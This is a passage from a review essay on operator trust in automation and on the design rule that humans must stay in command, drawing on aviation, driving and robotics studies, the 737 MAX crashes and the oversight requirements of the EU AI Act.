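In this model, a long record of success protects trust when a failure occurs. An operator who has seen five successes loses more than half of their trust, while one who has seen 500 loses very little. Trust takes longer to return to exactly its earlier level after a long record, but only because that level was so close to perfect. An operator who has seen 50 successes still has more trust after the failure than the operator with five would have after another 38 successes.

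The failure weight of 10 is probably too harsh. If the machine's reliability *r* stays constant, trust eventually settles at

*r* × success weight / (*r* × success weight + (1 − *r*) × failure weight)

If a success has a weight of 1 and a failure a weight of 10, an operator's trust in a machine that is right 90 per cent of the time would settle at only 0.47. Participants in the picture test gave such an aid an average of 81.6 out of 100 after the last trial. If their trust had settled by then, a failure weighed only about twice as much as a success. A smaller failure weight makes every drop in the table smaller, but trust still falls less after a long record than after a short one.

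In Lee and Moray's equation, by contrast, once trust has settled, a fault subtracts the same amount whether the machine has worked for 50 trials or 500, because the equation has no running total of successes. Its predictions differ most from those of Guo and Yang's model for machines that almost never fail, which neither experiment included. In Lee and Moray's experiment, the first fault came on trial 26. Guo and Yang's drones were right between 70 and 90 per cent of the time, and even at 90 per cent the chance of 50 successes in a row is about one in 200.

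Another known problem with the running totals is that they ignore order, so ten failures followed by 90 successes produce the same trust as the reverse. Yet Lee and See report that early experience has a lasting effect. When a machine starts out unreliable and improves, people continue to trust it less, and trust holds up better when reliability starts high and then declines. This supports the idea that a good start protects trust, but for a reason the model doesn't include. People may stop using a machine that begins badly and so never see it improve.

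An operator may also have good reason to disregard the past record. If a failure follows a software update, 500 successes with the old version may be weak evidence of the new one's reliability. The model would still count all of them. It also has no term for how surprising the failure was or for the operator's role at the time.

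## Whether surprise and a peripheral role deepen the loss of trust

The claim that sudden failures destroy a peripheral operator's trust combines three claims: that failures lower trust, that unexpected failures lower it more than expected ones, and that the same failure lowers it more in a peripheral operator than in one closely involved in the work.

Failures lowered trust in all the experiments with simulated plants, pictures and drones, and also in studies of other machines. *The Effects of Interaction Conflicts, Levels of Automation, and Frequency of Automation* (Halvachi, Nazari Shirehjini and colleagues, 2023) cites two such studies. In a driving-simulator experiment by Mishler and Chen with 122 people, trust fell both when the automation malfunctioned and when it only asked the driver to take over. In a route-planning experiment by de Vries and others, people trusted the planner less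 when it made more errors. But these results don't show that surprise or the operator's role matters.

### Failures that people expect

One way to test the effect of surprise is to tell only some people about a machine's limits in advance. *The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet and others, 2003) reports three studies in which students looked for a camouflaged soldier in slides of terrain, with help from an automated aid. The students trusted the aid at first, but after seeing it make errors, they distrusted even a reliable aid unless they had an explanation of why it might err. The explanation raised trust even when that trust was unwarranted.

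Kraus (2019), in *The more you know*, measured how trust changed during two driving-simulator experiments. Participants supervised a car that drove itself on a motorway while they played a game on a tablet. They rated their trust from 1 to 7 after each of several overtaking manoeuvres. Partway through, the car malfunctioned for some of them. It gave a signal, slowed down and stopped at the side of the road.

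In the second experiment, one group learned beforehand that reflections from large white surfaces, such as the side of a lorry, could confuse the sensors and make the car stop, and they also experienced a malfunction in a practice drive. Another group knew only that the car had a safe mode for malfunctions. In the first experiment, everyone had practised a malfunction, but nobody had heard what might cause one. The table shows the average ratings of the people who experienced a malfunction in the main drive.

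| Preparation | Before the malfunction | Just after it | One manoeuvre later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice only (first experiment, 16 people) | 5.69 | 5.06 | 5.74 |
| Neither practice nor explanation (second experiment, 11 people) | 5.60 | 5.13 | 5.55 |
| Practice and explanation (second experiment, 12 people) | 5.75 | 5.67 | 5.83 |

Trust dropped by about half a point or more in the groups without an explanation, but by only 0.08 points in the group that had one. That small drop looks like ordinary fluctuation, because people who had the explanation but met no malfunction rated their trust 0.12 points lower at the same stage. The explanation also didn't make people significantly more suspicious before the main drive. Practice alone doesn't seem to have protected trust, although the two experiments differed in other ways, such as the game people played.

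This evidence is promising but limited. Kraus tested whether trust dipped within each group but did not test whether the dips differed between groups. With 11 and 12 people in the groups, a significant dip in one but not the other could easily arise by chance. An 80 per cent chance of detecting a true difference of half a standard deviation would require about 64 people per group. The malfunction was also mild, since the car stopped safely by itself.

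Both sets of experiments also combine the effect of expecting a failure with the effect of understanding it. A driver can expect a car to fail without knowing why it will, or be surprised by a failure and understand its cause a moment later. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to compare people who got only a warning that failures happen, only an explanation of the cause afterwards, both, or neither. They would also have to check that the warning worked, since some of Victor and colleagues' drivers crashed despite hearing about their system's limits.

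In Kraus's first experiment, the car also asked every participant to take over at a system limit its designers had planned for. The first such request lowered average trust by about 0.2 points, compared with 0.6 for the malfunction. Surprise could explain the difference, but a malfunction is also stronger evidence that a car is unreliable than a planned limit is.

### When the failure comes

A failure should be more surprising after a long run without one. In *Factors that affect trust and reliance on an automated aid*, Sanchez complained that earlier research had focused on how often automation errs and almost completely ignored how its errors are distributed over time.

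Kraus's first experiment gives a hint about timing, because the car issued a second takeover request at the end of the drive. Among people who had experienced no malfunction, trust fell from 5.51 to 5.21 at the first request and then recovered to 5.33. At the second, it fell from 5.72 to 5.12, then to 5.02 after the car resumed driving. If a request counts as a failure, Guo and Yang's running totals predict a smaller drop the second time, because the car had a longer good record by then.

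People who experienced the malfunction between the two requests seemed to lose less trust at the second one, with average scores going from 5.99 to 5.80 and then 5.50. Perhaps they no longer expected the car to be perfect. But the groups were small, and the second request may have lowered trust more just because it came second.

In *Effects of changing reliability on trust of robot systems*, Desai, Medvedev and colleagues (2012) had people operate a robot whose reliability was set to drop at different points in a run. They found that the drops affected both trust and when people switched the robot's autonomy on or off. In *Trust, Shared Understanding and Locus of Control in Mixed-Initiative Robotic Systems*, Chiou, McCabe and colleagues (2021) summarise one of the results as showing that the effect of low reliability on trust becomes less apparent over time. This could mean that people recover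 from a drop or that later drops matter less to them.

The timing of a failure also affects whether researchers can detect its effect. By the last manoeuvre in Kraus's first experiment, people who had experienced the malfunction trusted the car about as much as those who hadn't. A researcher who measured trust only then would have concluded that the malfunction hadn't reduced it. Researchers who take a single rating at the end of an experiment can therefore miss an early loss of trust but detect an equal loss that comes late.

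### What a peripheral role could change

A peripheral operator might lose more trust than an involved one because they can't explain the fault. *Trust as Extended Control* (Schoeller, Miller and colleagues, 2021) describes trust as a sense of control over a machine that extends a person's own actions. In this theory, people gain that sense by predicting how the machine will respond and using feedback to check whether they were right. People who can't predict a machine's responses make only short-term plans with it, feel stressed and fall back on familiar methods. An operator who gets little feedback may therefore conclude from one unexplained fault that anything could go wrong.

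Schoeller and colleagues offer no data on this. Their idea of control also depends on what a person can do, not on what they do, so an idle operator who could step in and see the result might keep as much trust as a busy one.

A simple calculation suggests that operators who don't understand a fault wouldn't always lose too much trust. Suppose a machine has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a passing fault each time it runs, and the same chance of breaking down permanently (both numbers are invented). A failure is then equally likely to be either one. An involved operator can tell which it was, but a peripheral operator can't. The table shows how likely each operator should think the machine is to work next time.

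| | After a passing fault | After a permanent breakdown |
|---|---|---|
| Involved operator | almost 100% | 0% |
| Peripheral operator | about 50% | about 50% |

The peripheral operator's trust is badly calibrated, too low after a passing fault and too high after a permanent one. Averaged over both kinds of fault, the two operators lose the same amount of trust. An experiment that used only passing faults, as Kraus's did, would show peripheral operators losing more trust, while one that used only permanent faults would show them losing less.

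In this example, a long record of success doesn't protect trust, because operators can't tell from it whether the machine has just broken. If they instead average over the machine's whole history, as in the running totals, the long record that made them peripheral also limits how much trust they lose. A peripheral operator who never notices the fault has no reason to lose trust and may even gain some, as people did in Sibley and colleagues' search task.

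Involved operators may also blame themselves for a failure. Desai and colleagues found that participants tied their trust more strongly to their own actions than to the robot's performance. Someone who was steering may blame a collision on their own steering, while someone who was only watching can blame only the machine. Peripheral operators would then lose more trust, but everyone in that experiment took an active part, so the result doesn't show how passive operators would react.

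### Experiments on the operator's role

Halvachi and colleagues varied both the automation's role and its failures. People visited a simulated smart home on a website and used a phone menu to control the lights, television and other devices. At level 0, the home only carried out commands. At level 1, it also gave information and suggestions. At level 2, it proposed actions and waited for the user's approval, and at level 3, it acted without approval or notice.

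The failures were conflicts, in which the home worked against something the user had just done, for example by turning off a light to save energy. Low-conflict scenarios had at most one mild conflict, and high-conflict scenarios had more than three. Participants rated their trust once, after two scenarios of the same kind. Halvachi and colleagues received 324 responses and analysed the 128 that passed their checks for quality. The average scores were:

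| Level of automation | Trust | Acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| 0: obeys commands | 6.71 | 3.93 |
| 1: gives information and suggestions | 5.12 | 3.75 |
| 2: acts if the user agrees | 6.35 | 4.43 |
| 3: acts alone | 5.83 | 3.89 |

In a study of an automated home, the effect of conflict on trust depended significantly on the level of automation, and the researchers concluded that conflicts damage trust more at higher levels. But trust didn't fall steadily as automation increased. People trusted the home least at level 1, perhaps because its messages annoyed them. In some scenarios it repeated a warning about energy use every 30 seconds.

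The results at level 3 fit the conclusion better. Trust there averaged 6.71 with low conflict and 5.83 overall, which implies about 4.95 with high conflict if the groups were the same size. That would be a drop of nearly 1.8 points, compared with an average drop of about 0.2 at the other three levels. A drop that large should be easy to detect with 16 people in each group, yet Halvachi and colleagues seem to report, in an unclear sentence, that conflict made no significant difference to trust at any single level.

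Even if the effect is real, it may have little to do with being peripheral. Conflicts did more harm at higher levels of automation, since a user can ignore an unwelcome suggestion but not a light that keeps switching off. The researchers' example also varies the harm along with the person's role. A home that suggests the wrong menu for a work lunch wastes a few seconds of its owner's time, while one that orders ten cheeseburgers without asking ruins the meeting. A study could isolate the effect of the role only if failures did the same damage at every level.

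The participants also differed from peripheral operators in being active. They had just given a command when the home overrode it, so they were likely to notice. The conflicts weren't entirely unexpected, because participants knew from the instructions that the home might not carry out some of their commands. They rated their trust only once, so their earlier level of trust is unknown.

Halvachi and colleagues also cite an experiment by Lyons and others in which a robot's unexpected behaviour harmed trust less when the robot gave explanations. They take this to suggest that people lose less trust at lower levels of automation. But a robot can give explanations at any level, so the result fits better with the studies of forewarning.

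Chiou and colleagues varied how much authority twenty people had over a simulated rescue robot. The operators could steer it with a joypad or choose a point on a map and let it find its own way. In one group of ten, only the operator could switch between these modes, while in the other group the robot could switch as well. In each of the five trials, noise in the robot's laser sensor made its autonomous navigation worse for 30 seconds.

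People who shared authority with the robot rated their trust in it at 4.71 out of 5 on average, compared with 4.39 among those who had sole authority. The difference was not statistically significant, so the experiment did not find that sharing authority reduced trust. Trust also rose significantly over the five trials among those who shared authority. But both groups let the robot navigate for more than three-quarters of the time, so neither clearly had a more peripheral role in practice. Every trial also contained the same sensor problem, so the experiment can't show how much a failure reduced either group's trust.

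The "locus of control" in the paper's title is the personality trait, meaning how strongly people believe that their own actions determine events. Among operators with sole authority, those who believed this more strongly trusted the robot less. The researchers found no such link among those who shared authority. With only ten people in each group and many correlations tested, this pattern could easily be due to chance.

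Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018) found that people used an algorithm more when they could adjust it slightly. Even a small say in the result may therefore make people more willing to rely on a machine. However, this finding about use doesn't show that people who have a say lose less trust when the machine fails.

None of these experiments directly tests whether peripheral operators lose more trust. A direct test would give two groups the same machine with the same track record. One group would make decisions during the work, and the other would only monitor. Both would then face the same failure with the same consequences, and an alarm would ensure that everyone noticed it. Participants would rate their trust before and after the failure.

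Giving both groups the same experience is difficult because people who make decisions change what happens. Researchers could get around this by showing each monitoring participant a replay of another participant's run. They would also need to include both temporary and permanent faults to find out whether peripheral operators become more distrustful in general or just worse at telling the two apart.

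### What people do after losing trust

People who lose trust in a machine may stop using it and be slow to return. According to Chiou and colleagues, participants in the 2012 robot experiment were slower to return to autonomous driving after reliability improved than they had been to leave it.

This delay can do more harm than the original fault. Suppose, using invented rates, that a machine makes one error in 1,000 tasks and a practised operator makes one in 100. An operator who does the next 500 tasks by hand after a failure will make five errors on average, while the machine would have averaged half an error. If the operator is out of practice and makes one error in 50, the average rises to ten. Distrust would therefore lead to more errors among peripheral operators whose skills have faded than among practised operators, even if the peripheral operators lose no more trust.

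An operator can also leave the machine on but override it needlessly. Among people who shared authority with Chiou and colleagues' robot, those who felt that they and the robot understood each other switched modes less often and finished sooner. The others may have stepped in because they couldn't predict the robot, like the British railway signallers, so counting overrides after a failure is a poor way to measure lost trust.

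An operator who distrusts an alarm may ignore it or switch it off. Suppose a fault occurs on one flight in 1,000, and an alarm catches 99 per cent of faults but also sounds on 1 per cent of flights without one. In 100,000 flights, 100 have a fault, and the alarm gives 99 real warnings and 999 false ones. A crew could reasonably say the alarm is usually wrong when it sounds. But if crews disabled it, they would lose the warning for 99 of the 100 faults.

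Acceptance of a machine doesn't always follow trust in it. In the smart-home experiment, people gave the highest trust scores to the home that only obeyed commands, but they were readiest to accept the one that proposed actions and asked before taking them. Overall, trust accounted for about a third of the variation in acceptance (a correlation of 0.57). This may overstate the link, because one of the acceptance questions was whether the home "can be counted on", which is close to a question about trust.

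If operators weigh their trust in automation against their confidence in doing the job by hand, peripheral operators whose skills have faded may leave it on even after a bad failure has made them distrust it. They could lose more trust than involved operators and still change their behaviour less. Researchers who recorded only how often people used the automation would then wrongly conclude that peripheral operators had lost less trust.

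## The rule that the human must stay at the locus of control

A widely repeated design rule is that the human must stay at the locus of control. The rule is meant to keep operators from depending on a machine they no longer trust. For example, a captain should always be able to see what the fuel computer is doing, stop it and move the fuel herself.

It is unclear who first worded the rule this way. Billings used the phrase "locus of control" in 1991, but only in passing, when saying that the aircraft is what is being controlled, wherever that locus may be. He also warned about shifts in the "locus of command" from pilots to air traffic computers, and wanted everyone concerned to agree before designers went further. In his own version of the rule, a pilot may hand control to an autopilot for hours but must remain in command of it. This is more practical than the literal wording, which would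 rule out most automation.

### Billings's chain of principles

In 1985, *Cockpit Automation* criticized aviation for having no philosophy of automation. Billings tried to supply one by deriving principles from the single premise that the pilot bears ultimate responsibility for the safety of the flight. US regulations give the pilot almost unlimited authority to meet that responsibility. Billings therefore took as an axiom that the human operator must be in command, and the other principles describe what command requires.

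A commander must be actively involved, either flying the aircraft or managing the people and machines that fly it. Billings blamed several accidents, including the China Airlines dive of 1985, partly on pilots who had become too remote from the details.

The commander must be informed to be involved. Billings wrote that decisions approach randomness without information, though too much information can be at least as dangerous as too little. Pilots also need information about the automation, because they must watch for a failing computer as they would for a failing colleague.

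Pilots must therefore be able to monitor the automated systems. Critical flight computers often run two or three programs in parallel and compare the results, and some outvote a program that disagrees. Most aircraft systems of the time alerted pilots only when the units disagreed or a failure disrupted the function, and the pilots then usually had to take over. Billings wanted them to be able to follow both the automation and its results all along.

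People can monitor a machine only if they know what it should do next, so automation must be predictable and also look predictable to its operators. Some high-performance aircraft climbed towards their selected altitude so fast that pilots doubted the aircraft would level off. The pilots slowed the climb themselves, which cancelled the function that would have levelled the aircraft.

Because people make mistakes too, the automation must monitor the pilot. This is hard because a computer can't distinguish a deliberate decision to do nothing from a failure to act. Finally, each party must know what the others intend. Pilots tell controllers their intentions in a flight plan, and controllers reply with clearances, but this exchange can break down in an emergency. In one study that Billings cites, handling an in-flight emergency led to a further problem about a third of the time.

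The step from responsibility to command is moral and legal, because it seems unfair to hold someone responsible for what they can't change. The step from command to involvement is a claim about human abilities, which experiments can test. Endsley and Kiris found that awareness depended on how much control people kept, which supports the claim. But the nuclear operators' awareness improved with automation, which suggests that people can stay informed with less to do.

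The chain also gives no reason to have a responsible human in the first place. Billings argued for one separately, on the grounds that people can pick out a signal from noise, reason under uncertainty and cope with failures that no designer foresaw, such as the engine failure that crippled a United Airlines DC-10 at Sioux City in 1989. He thought computers could do this only in narrow, well-understood situations. That part of his case depends on what computers can do, so it needs rechecking as they improve.

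HindSight, a magazine on air traffic safety, restated the principles for controllers almost word for word. In a later editorial, Shorrock called them "solid to this day" and said the first three apply even without automation.

### Designing for people who will rely on the machine

Billings wanted pilots to stay involved but did not expect them to remain suspicious. One of his guidelines is to "Assume that pilots will rely on reliable automation, because they will." This puts more of the burden on designers. They should display flight-critical information only if it is reliable. If a computer has processed the information, pilots should be able to look up the data behind it. The display should also show whether the automation is working and the state of whatever it controls.

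He was less sure what to do about future systems that would recommend decisions. A pilot may notice when a pump malfunctions but may not be able to tell a poor recommendation from a good one.

Wiener and Curry had made many of the same points in 1980. They thought designers should first ask whether to automate a task at all, and suspected that cockpit automation had already gone beyond the best level. They also distinguished automating control, which leaves the person to monitor the machine, from automating monitoring, where the person keeps control and the machine watches for errors. Designers can do either without the other. The ground proximity warning, which sounds when an aircraft gets too close to terrain, automates monitoring. Pilots denounced its false alarms, but collisions with terrain fell sharply after the US required it in 1974.

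Wiener and Curry's 15 guidelines cover automation for both control and monitoring. For control, they wanted systems that operators can easily interpret and that do a task the way the operator would. Airline pilots often left one autopilot function off, even on flights across the country, because it rocked the wings and made passengers uncomfortable. They also wanted automation to keep peaks of work from becoming excessive, so that people have time to monitor. If it leaves people with very little work, designers should add meaningful duties, not "make-work". For monitoring, Wiener and Curry asked for few false alarms, clear signs of what set off each alarm, and a quick way for crews to check whether it was genuine.

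A 1979 crash shows why they were cautious. The Nord 262, a small twin-propeller airliner, had a device that detected a loss of engine power after takeoff and turned that engine's propeller blades edge-on to the wind to reduce drag. It was meant to stop crews from shutting down the wrong engine. Shortly after one aircraft left Los Angeles, a broken hose made the device act on a healthy right engine. The crew then shut down the left engine, which was also working, and people died when the aircraft came down in the Pacific.

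Wiener and Curry admitted that their guidelines often conflict. Billings found that the qualities he wanted in automation conflict too. For example, adaptable automation offers pilots many ways to fly, but each added option makes the aircraft's behavior harder to predict. In 1976 a crew landed a wide-body jet without noticing that the autopilot was still engaged in a mode that changed how the aircraft responded to the controls, and the tail struck the runway. Some airlines responded by disabling that mode.

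### Four checks

The rule is too vague to apply directly to a design, but designers can check four things: who can start, stop and override the automation; whether its limits on the operator are soft or hard; whether it needs the operator's consent to act or only allows a veto; and whether the operator has meaningful tasks.

Some engine controllers in Billings's time would have failed the first check. They cut an engine back to idle if it turned too fast, even if no other engine was running. The pilot could not disable this feature. Billings called such automation potentially "insubordinate".

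It also matters who made the decision that the machine carries out. In 1976 a false stall warning sounded as a DC-9 was about to lift off at Denver. The crew had a split second to choose between stopping, with too little runway left, and flying an aircraft that might not stay in the air. They tried to stop but ran off the end of the runway. There were injuries but no deaths. Wiener and Curry remarked that if a computer had made this decision, it would have been in the hands of "some distant software designer", which would have placed the locus of control with someone who had made the choice years before the flight.

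A soft limit warns or resists pilots who exceed it but lets them continue, while a hard limit stops them. Billings preferred soft limits. He cited a pilot of a modern wide-body aircraft who avoided a collision by banking abruptly to 50 degrees, and several crews who exceeded the permitted structural load and nearly always recovered the aircraft, though with damage. Hard limits would have made those manoeuvres impossible. But his examples come only from emergencies in which exceeding the limit helped. A fair comparison would also count crashes caused by pilot errors that a hard limit would have prevented.

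### Consent before action or veto after it

The National Research Council's *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998) sets out a ten-level scale of automation that separates consent from veto. At level 5, the computer carries out its suggestion only if the human approves. At level 6, it gives the human a limited time to veto the suggestion before carrying it out. At level 7, it acts first and informs the human afterwards.

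The two arrangements differ most when the human does nothing. Suppose that a computer proposes 1,000 actions and that 990 of them are right. The operator pays attention to 80 per cent of the proposals and always judges those correctly. (All these numbers are invented.)

| Arrangement | Right actions not taken | Wrong actions taken |
|---|---|---|
| Consent, and the operator approves nothing unread | 198 | 0 |
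| Consent, and the operator approves the rest out of habit | 0 | 2 |
| Veto | 0 | 2 |

Genuine consent is better than a veto only if one wrong action does more harm than 99 missed ones. The operator's attentiveness doesn't affect this threshold, because attention changes both kinds of error in the same proportion. But the threshold rises as the machine becomes more reliable. If 999 of the 1,000 proposals were right, one wrong action would have to do more harm than 999 missed ones. As machines improve, designers therefore have more reason to switch from consent to veto, which makes the operator more peripheral.

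The second row shows the perfunctory consent that Billings feared, which protects no better than a veto. As one remedy, he suggested showing pilots the consequences of a new clearance before they accept it. He also wanted them to be able to negotiate part of a clearance, such as the altitude, instead of accepting or rejecting all of it.

A veto is worthless if the human has too little time to use it. A question raised in an article on SKYbrary, an aviation safety site, is whether a controller would have time to drop an unrelated task, understand the situation, decide and contact the aircraft.

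The National Research Council recommends automating decisions less when their outcomes are uncertain and risky. Passing an aircraft from one controller to another has a predictable result, so a computer can safely do more of it. Giving a pilot an instruction is riskier because the pilot may be unable to comply or may follow it incorrectly.

Billings illustrates meaningful tasks with the critical speeds for approach and landing. The flight computer looks these up itself, but designers could make pilots enter or confirm them. Confirming the speeds is quicker but may leave pilots less aware of them. He also cites reports from Soviet scientists that cosmonauts on long missions became intolerant of routine tasks and did them much worse, but still responded well to new and demanding ones. One way to tell a meaningful task from make-work is to ask whether doing it badly would change anything.

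### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing's original flight-control software for the 737 MAX shows how a system can fail these checks. The MAX's engines are larger and further forward than those on earlier 737s, so the nose rises more readily when the aircraft is already flying nose-high. Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to counteract this by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the adjustable surface on the tail, to push the nose down. MCAS operated only with the flaps up and the autopilot off.

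The original version relied on one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. On Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, that sensor gave a false high reading and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. The two crashes killed 346 people. Boeing then redesigned the software, and US regulators cleared the aircraft to fly again in November 2020.

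| Check | Original MCAS | Redesigned MCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Start, stop and override | One faulty sensor could start it. Pilots could interrupt it with the trim switches, but it could start again five seconds later. Only the cut-out switches stopped it for good. | It compares both sensors and stays off if they disagree. It acts once per event. |
| Limits on the human | Pulling back on the control column did not stop it, although this stops other automatic nose-down trim on the 737. Repeated activations could overpower the pilot's pull. | It can't move the stabiliser further than pilots can counteract with the column. |
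| Consent or veto | It acted without asking or announcing itself. | It still acts without asking. |
| Meaningful tasks | The pilots were flying by hand. | The pilots are still flying by hand. |

The pilots could override MCAS with cut-out switches. The evening before the Lion Air crash, another crew on the same aircraft met the same fault, used the switches and completed the flight with help from an off-duty pilot in the cockpit. But Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, so a crew had to recognise the problem from its symptoms while several other warnings were going off. On flight 610, the captain countered the software more than 20 times without shutting it off.

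The Ethiopian crew knew about MCAS because Boeing and regulators had issued warnings after the first crash. They used the cut-out switches, which stopped MCAS but also disconnected the electric trim. To undo what the software had already done, they had only a hand wheel, which was too hard to turn at the speed they were flying. They apparently switched the electric trim back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

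Boeing had assumed that pilots would correct an unwanted activation within seconds. Johnsen and Park (2025), in *Meaningful human control in digitalization, automation/AI, and remote oversight*, report that people in a crisis can take ten minutes to observe, understand and act correctly. They cite the MAX accidents as an example of the harm that can result from neglecting human factors in design.

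These crews were hand-flying the aircraft and working hard, so they were not peripheral in the usual sense. But a computer they could not effectively overrule was controlling the stabiliser. Keeping operators busy is therefore not enough to keep them at the locus of control. The redesign also suggests that consent isn't always necessary. The new software still moves the stabiliser without the pilot's consent, but it has so little authority that the pilot can overpower it without first diagnosing the problem.

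### Where the rule has official force

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act is the closest thing to a general legal version of the rule. It requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, watch for malfunctions and interpret its output. They must also be able to disregard or reverse that output, and to interrupt the system with a stop button or similar control. The Act explicitly mentions automation bias and requires that overseers be able to remain aware of it, which is similar to Billings's advice about reliance.

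Of the four checks, Article 14 is strongest on stopping and overriding. It doesn't generally require consent before each action. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd, where in most cases nobody may act on a match until two people have separately verified it. The article also doesn't require that overseers have meaningful work between interventions, so a company could comply on paper by seating a trained person in front of a screen where almost nothing happens.

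These duties are not yet in force. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that the EU had postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products.

Johnsen and Park think human oversight is too weak an aim and prefer "meaningful human control", a term from debates about autonomous weapons. They mean that people, technology and organisation must together let humans keep control well enough to avoid accidents, given human abilities and limits. This covers staffing, training and workload as well as the machine. The standard is more demanding than a requirement for a stop button, but harder for an inspector to check.

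Article 14 does not apply directly to airliners, but the Act requires the European Commission to take the article's requirements into account when making aviation rules for AI. In 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published guidance on machine learning that sorts applications by how much authority the human keeps. At level 1, AI assists a person, who keeps full authority. At level 2, people and AI work as a team. In the lower half of this level, the AI carries out tasks under the person's direction. In the upper half, the person has only partial authority, and the AI can make some decisions under supervision. At level 3, which the guidance does not cover, the AI acts largely or entirely without supervision. EASA therefore lets the degree of human authority vary between systems, whereas Billings treated human command as an axiom.

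In guidance reproduced by Patient Safety Learning, Britain's Chartered Institute of Ergonomics and Human Factors advises organisations to specify when automation may acquire information, interpret it, decide or act without human oversight. It also asks them to accept that people will still have to monitor the automation and answer for its performance.

### Too much automation or too little feedback?

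Norman argues that the rule addresses the wrong problem. He imagines a captain who hands the aircraft either to an autopilot or to a first officer. The captain has stopped flying in both cases. But if an engine gradually lost power, the first officer would probably remark that he had to correct more and more, while the autopilot would correct silently. Norman concludes that the captain loses track because the autopilot does not report its corrections, not because someone or something else is flying.

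He supports this with a report from a crew whose autopilot was quietly compensating for a fuel leak. The second officer mentioned a puzzling gauge reading before he understood it. The captain sent him to look at the wing, then noticed that the control wheel was turned to one side. They discovered that the aircraft was about 2,000 pounds out of balance.

Norman's other example is a commuter aircraft that crashed on Cape Cod in 1979 after its captain became incapacitated during the approach. The first officer called out that they were too low and got no answer, but this captain rarely answered, so the first officer couldn't tell from the silence that anything was wrong. In an earlier United Airlines simulator study, captains pretended to be subtly incapacitated, and a quarter of the aircraft hit the ground. Norman uses the crash to show that crews can lose track of what is happening without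 any automation, but it also shows that a human colleague can be as uninformative as an autopilot.

Billings could accept most of this, since information is one of his own principles. He and Norman disagree over whether good feedback would be enough for someone who does nothing with it. Some drivers in Victor and colleagues' study crashed into an object they were looking at, which suggests that feedback sometimes isn't enough. Norman also concedes that designers don't yet know how to give feedback in a natural way. Adding more alarms wouldn't solve the problem. Wiener and Curry had already counted 455 warnings and caution alerts on the Boeing 747.

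### One phrase with several meanings

Thomas Sheridan, an MIT engineer who helped review Billings's report, later objected that people use "human-centred automation" to mean conflicting things. Some mean keeping the human as the final authority. Others mean making the operator's job easier, reducing human error, giving operators all the information they might want, or earning their trust.

A designer can't fully meet all of these goals at once. The surest way to reduce operators' errors is often to take away their authority, and giving them all the information they might want can make their work harder. Increasing operators' trust is a dubious goal if the machine isn't trustworthy.

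Billings can answer part of this objection because he says which meaning he has in mind, which is that the operator must be in command and everything else serves that. But he also calls for automation that resists human error, so designers still have to decide how far a machine may go to prevent a mistake. The four checks don't settle this either, though they require designers to state their choice openly.

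### Control in name only

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that nominal control can harm the operator who has it. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she compares such operators to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. When an automated system fails, the nearest human takes the blame, even if they had little real control, which protects the technology's reputation.

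After the two MAX crashes, Dennis Muilenburg, then Boeing's chief executive, said that in some cases the pilots had not completely followed the procedures. That may be accurate, but it directs attention to the last people who could have prevented the crashes and away from those who connected the software to a single sensor and left it out of the manual.

Elish's argument is a serious problem for a weak version of the rule, in which a company adds an approval button and considers the human in control. Maritimt's *Why meaningful human control matters more as AI and autonomy advance* says such buttons give only the appearance of control if operators lack the information, understanding or opportunity to use them well.

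It is less of a problem for Billings's full chain, which can be read in reverse. If a company can't give operators the information, time and authority they need to command a system, the operators aren't in command, and it is unfair to hold them responsible for what the system does. The company would have to accept responsibility itself or change the design. But companies have an obvious incentive to keep the half of the rule that makes operators responsible and skimp on the half that requires giving them the means to command.

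### All or nothing

Young and Stanton (2023), in *To automate or not to automate*, would avoid the problem by keeping people out of the supervisor's role. Under their "cliff-edge" principle, a human should keep doing a task until a machine can do all of it with perfect reliability. Designers would skip the intermediate stages, in which a machine does most of the work and a person stands by. Young and Stanton exempt functions that need little conscious thought or that require faster reactions than people have, such as stability control in a car.

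In the meantime, they would use the same technology to inform people. The sensors in adaptive cruise control, for example, could warn a driver who is closing in too fast on the car in front, instead of slowing the car automatically. The driver would get help with a judgement that people find difficult, but would keep control of the car and stay in practice.

The main argument against waiting is that imperfect automation may still save lives. Young and Stanton cite a model by Kalra and Groves in which automated cars that are only slightly safer than human drivers could save hundreds of thousands of lives over 15 to 30 years. Young and Stanton reply that such estimates may not account for how badly people perform as a backup.

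The dispute depends on how much worse people get at handling danger. Suppose, with invented numbers, that drivers meet 1,000 dangerous situations and mishandle 2 per cent of them, causing 20 crashes. A partly automated car deals with 950 of these situations safely and leaves 50 to the driver. It is safer than manual driving unless the driver mishandles more than 20 of the 50, or 40 per cent, which is 20 times the original rate. If the car dealt with only half of the situations, the break-even rate would be only twice the original.

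Requiring perfect reliability is therefore too strict as a general rule, since in this example it would rule out a car that prevented most crashes. The principle is more convincing where a machine does a modest share of the work but makes people much worse at the rest, or where advice alone would bring most of the benefit. The good safety record of partly automated airliners also counts against a strict version of the principle.

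Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, treats automation and human control as two separate scales and argues that good designs can be high on both. A phone camera, for example, sets the focus and exposure by itself, but the user decides what to photograph and when, and can adjust the settings or delete the picture. On the National Research Council's scale, by contrast, each step up in automation leaves the human with less choice.

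Shneiderman doesn't think every system should be high on both scales. He wants designers to recognise when full human control or full computer control is necessary, and to avoid too much of either. An airbag, for example, needs full computer control because it has to inflate without waiting for a person's approval.

Combining high automation with high human control is often harder than it is with a camera. A camera's user sees the result at once and loses almost nothing if it is bad. A pilot supervising a flight computer may not see the result of a mistyped waypoint for hours, and can't delete it. High automation and high human control are compatible when people can inspect what the machine has done and reverse it before it does harm. Otherwise, an operator can have full formal authority to intervene and still be too late, as the Ethiopian crew were.

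## Keeping operators involved and restoring trust after a failure

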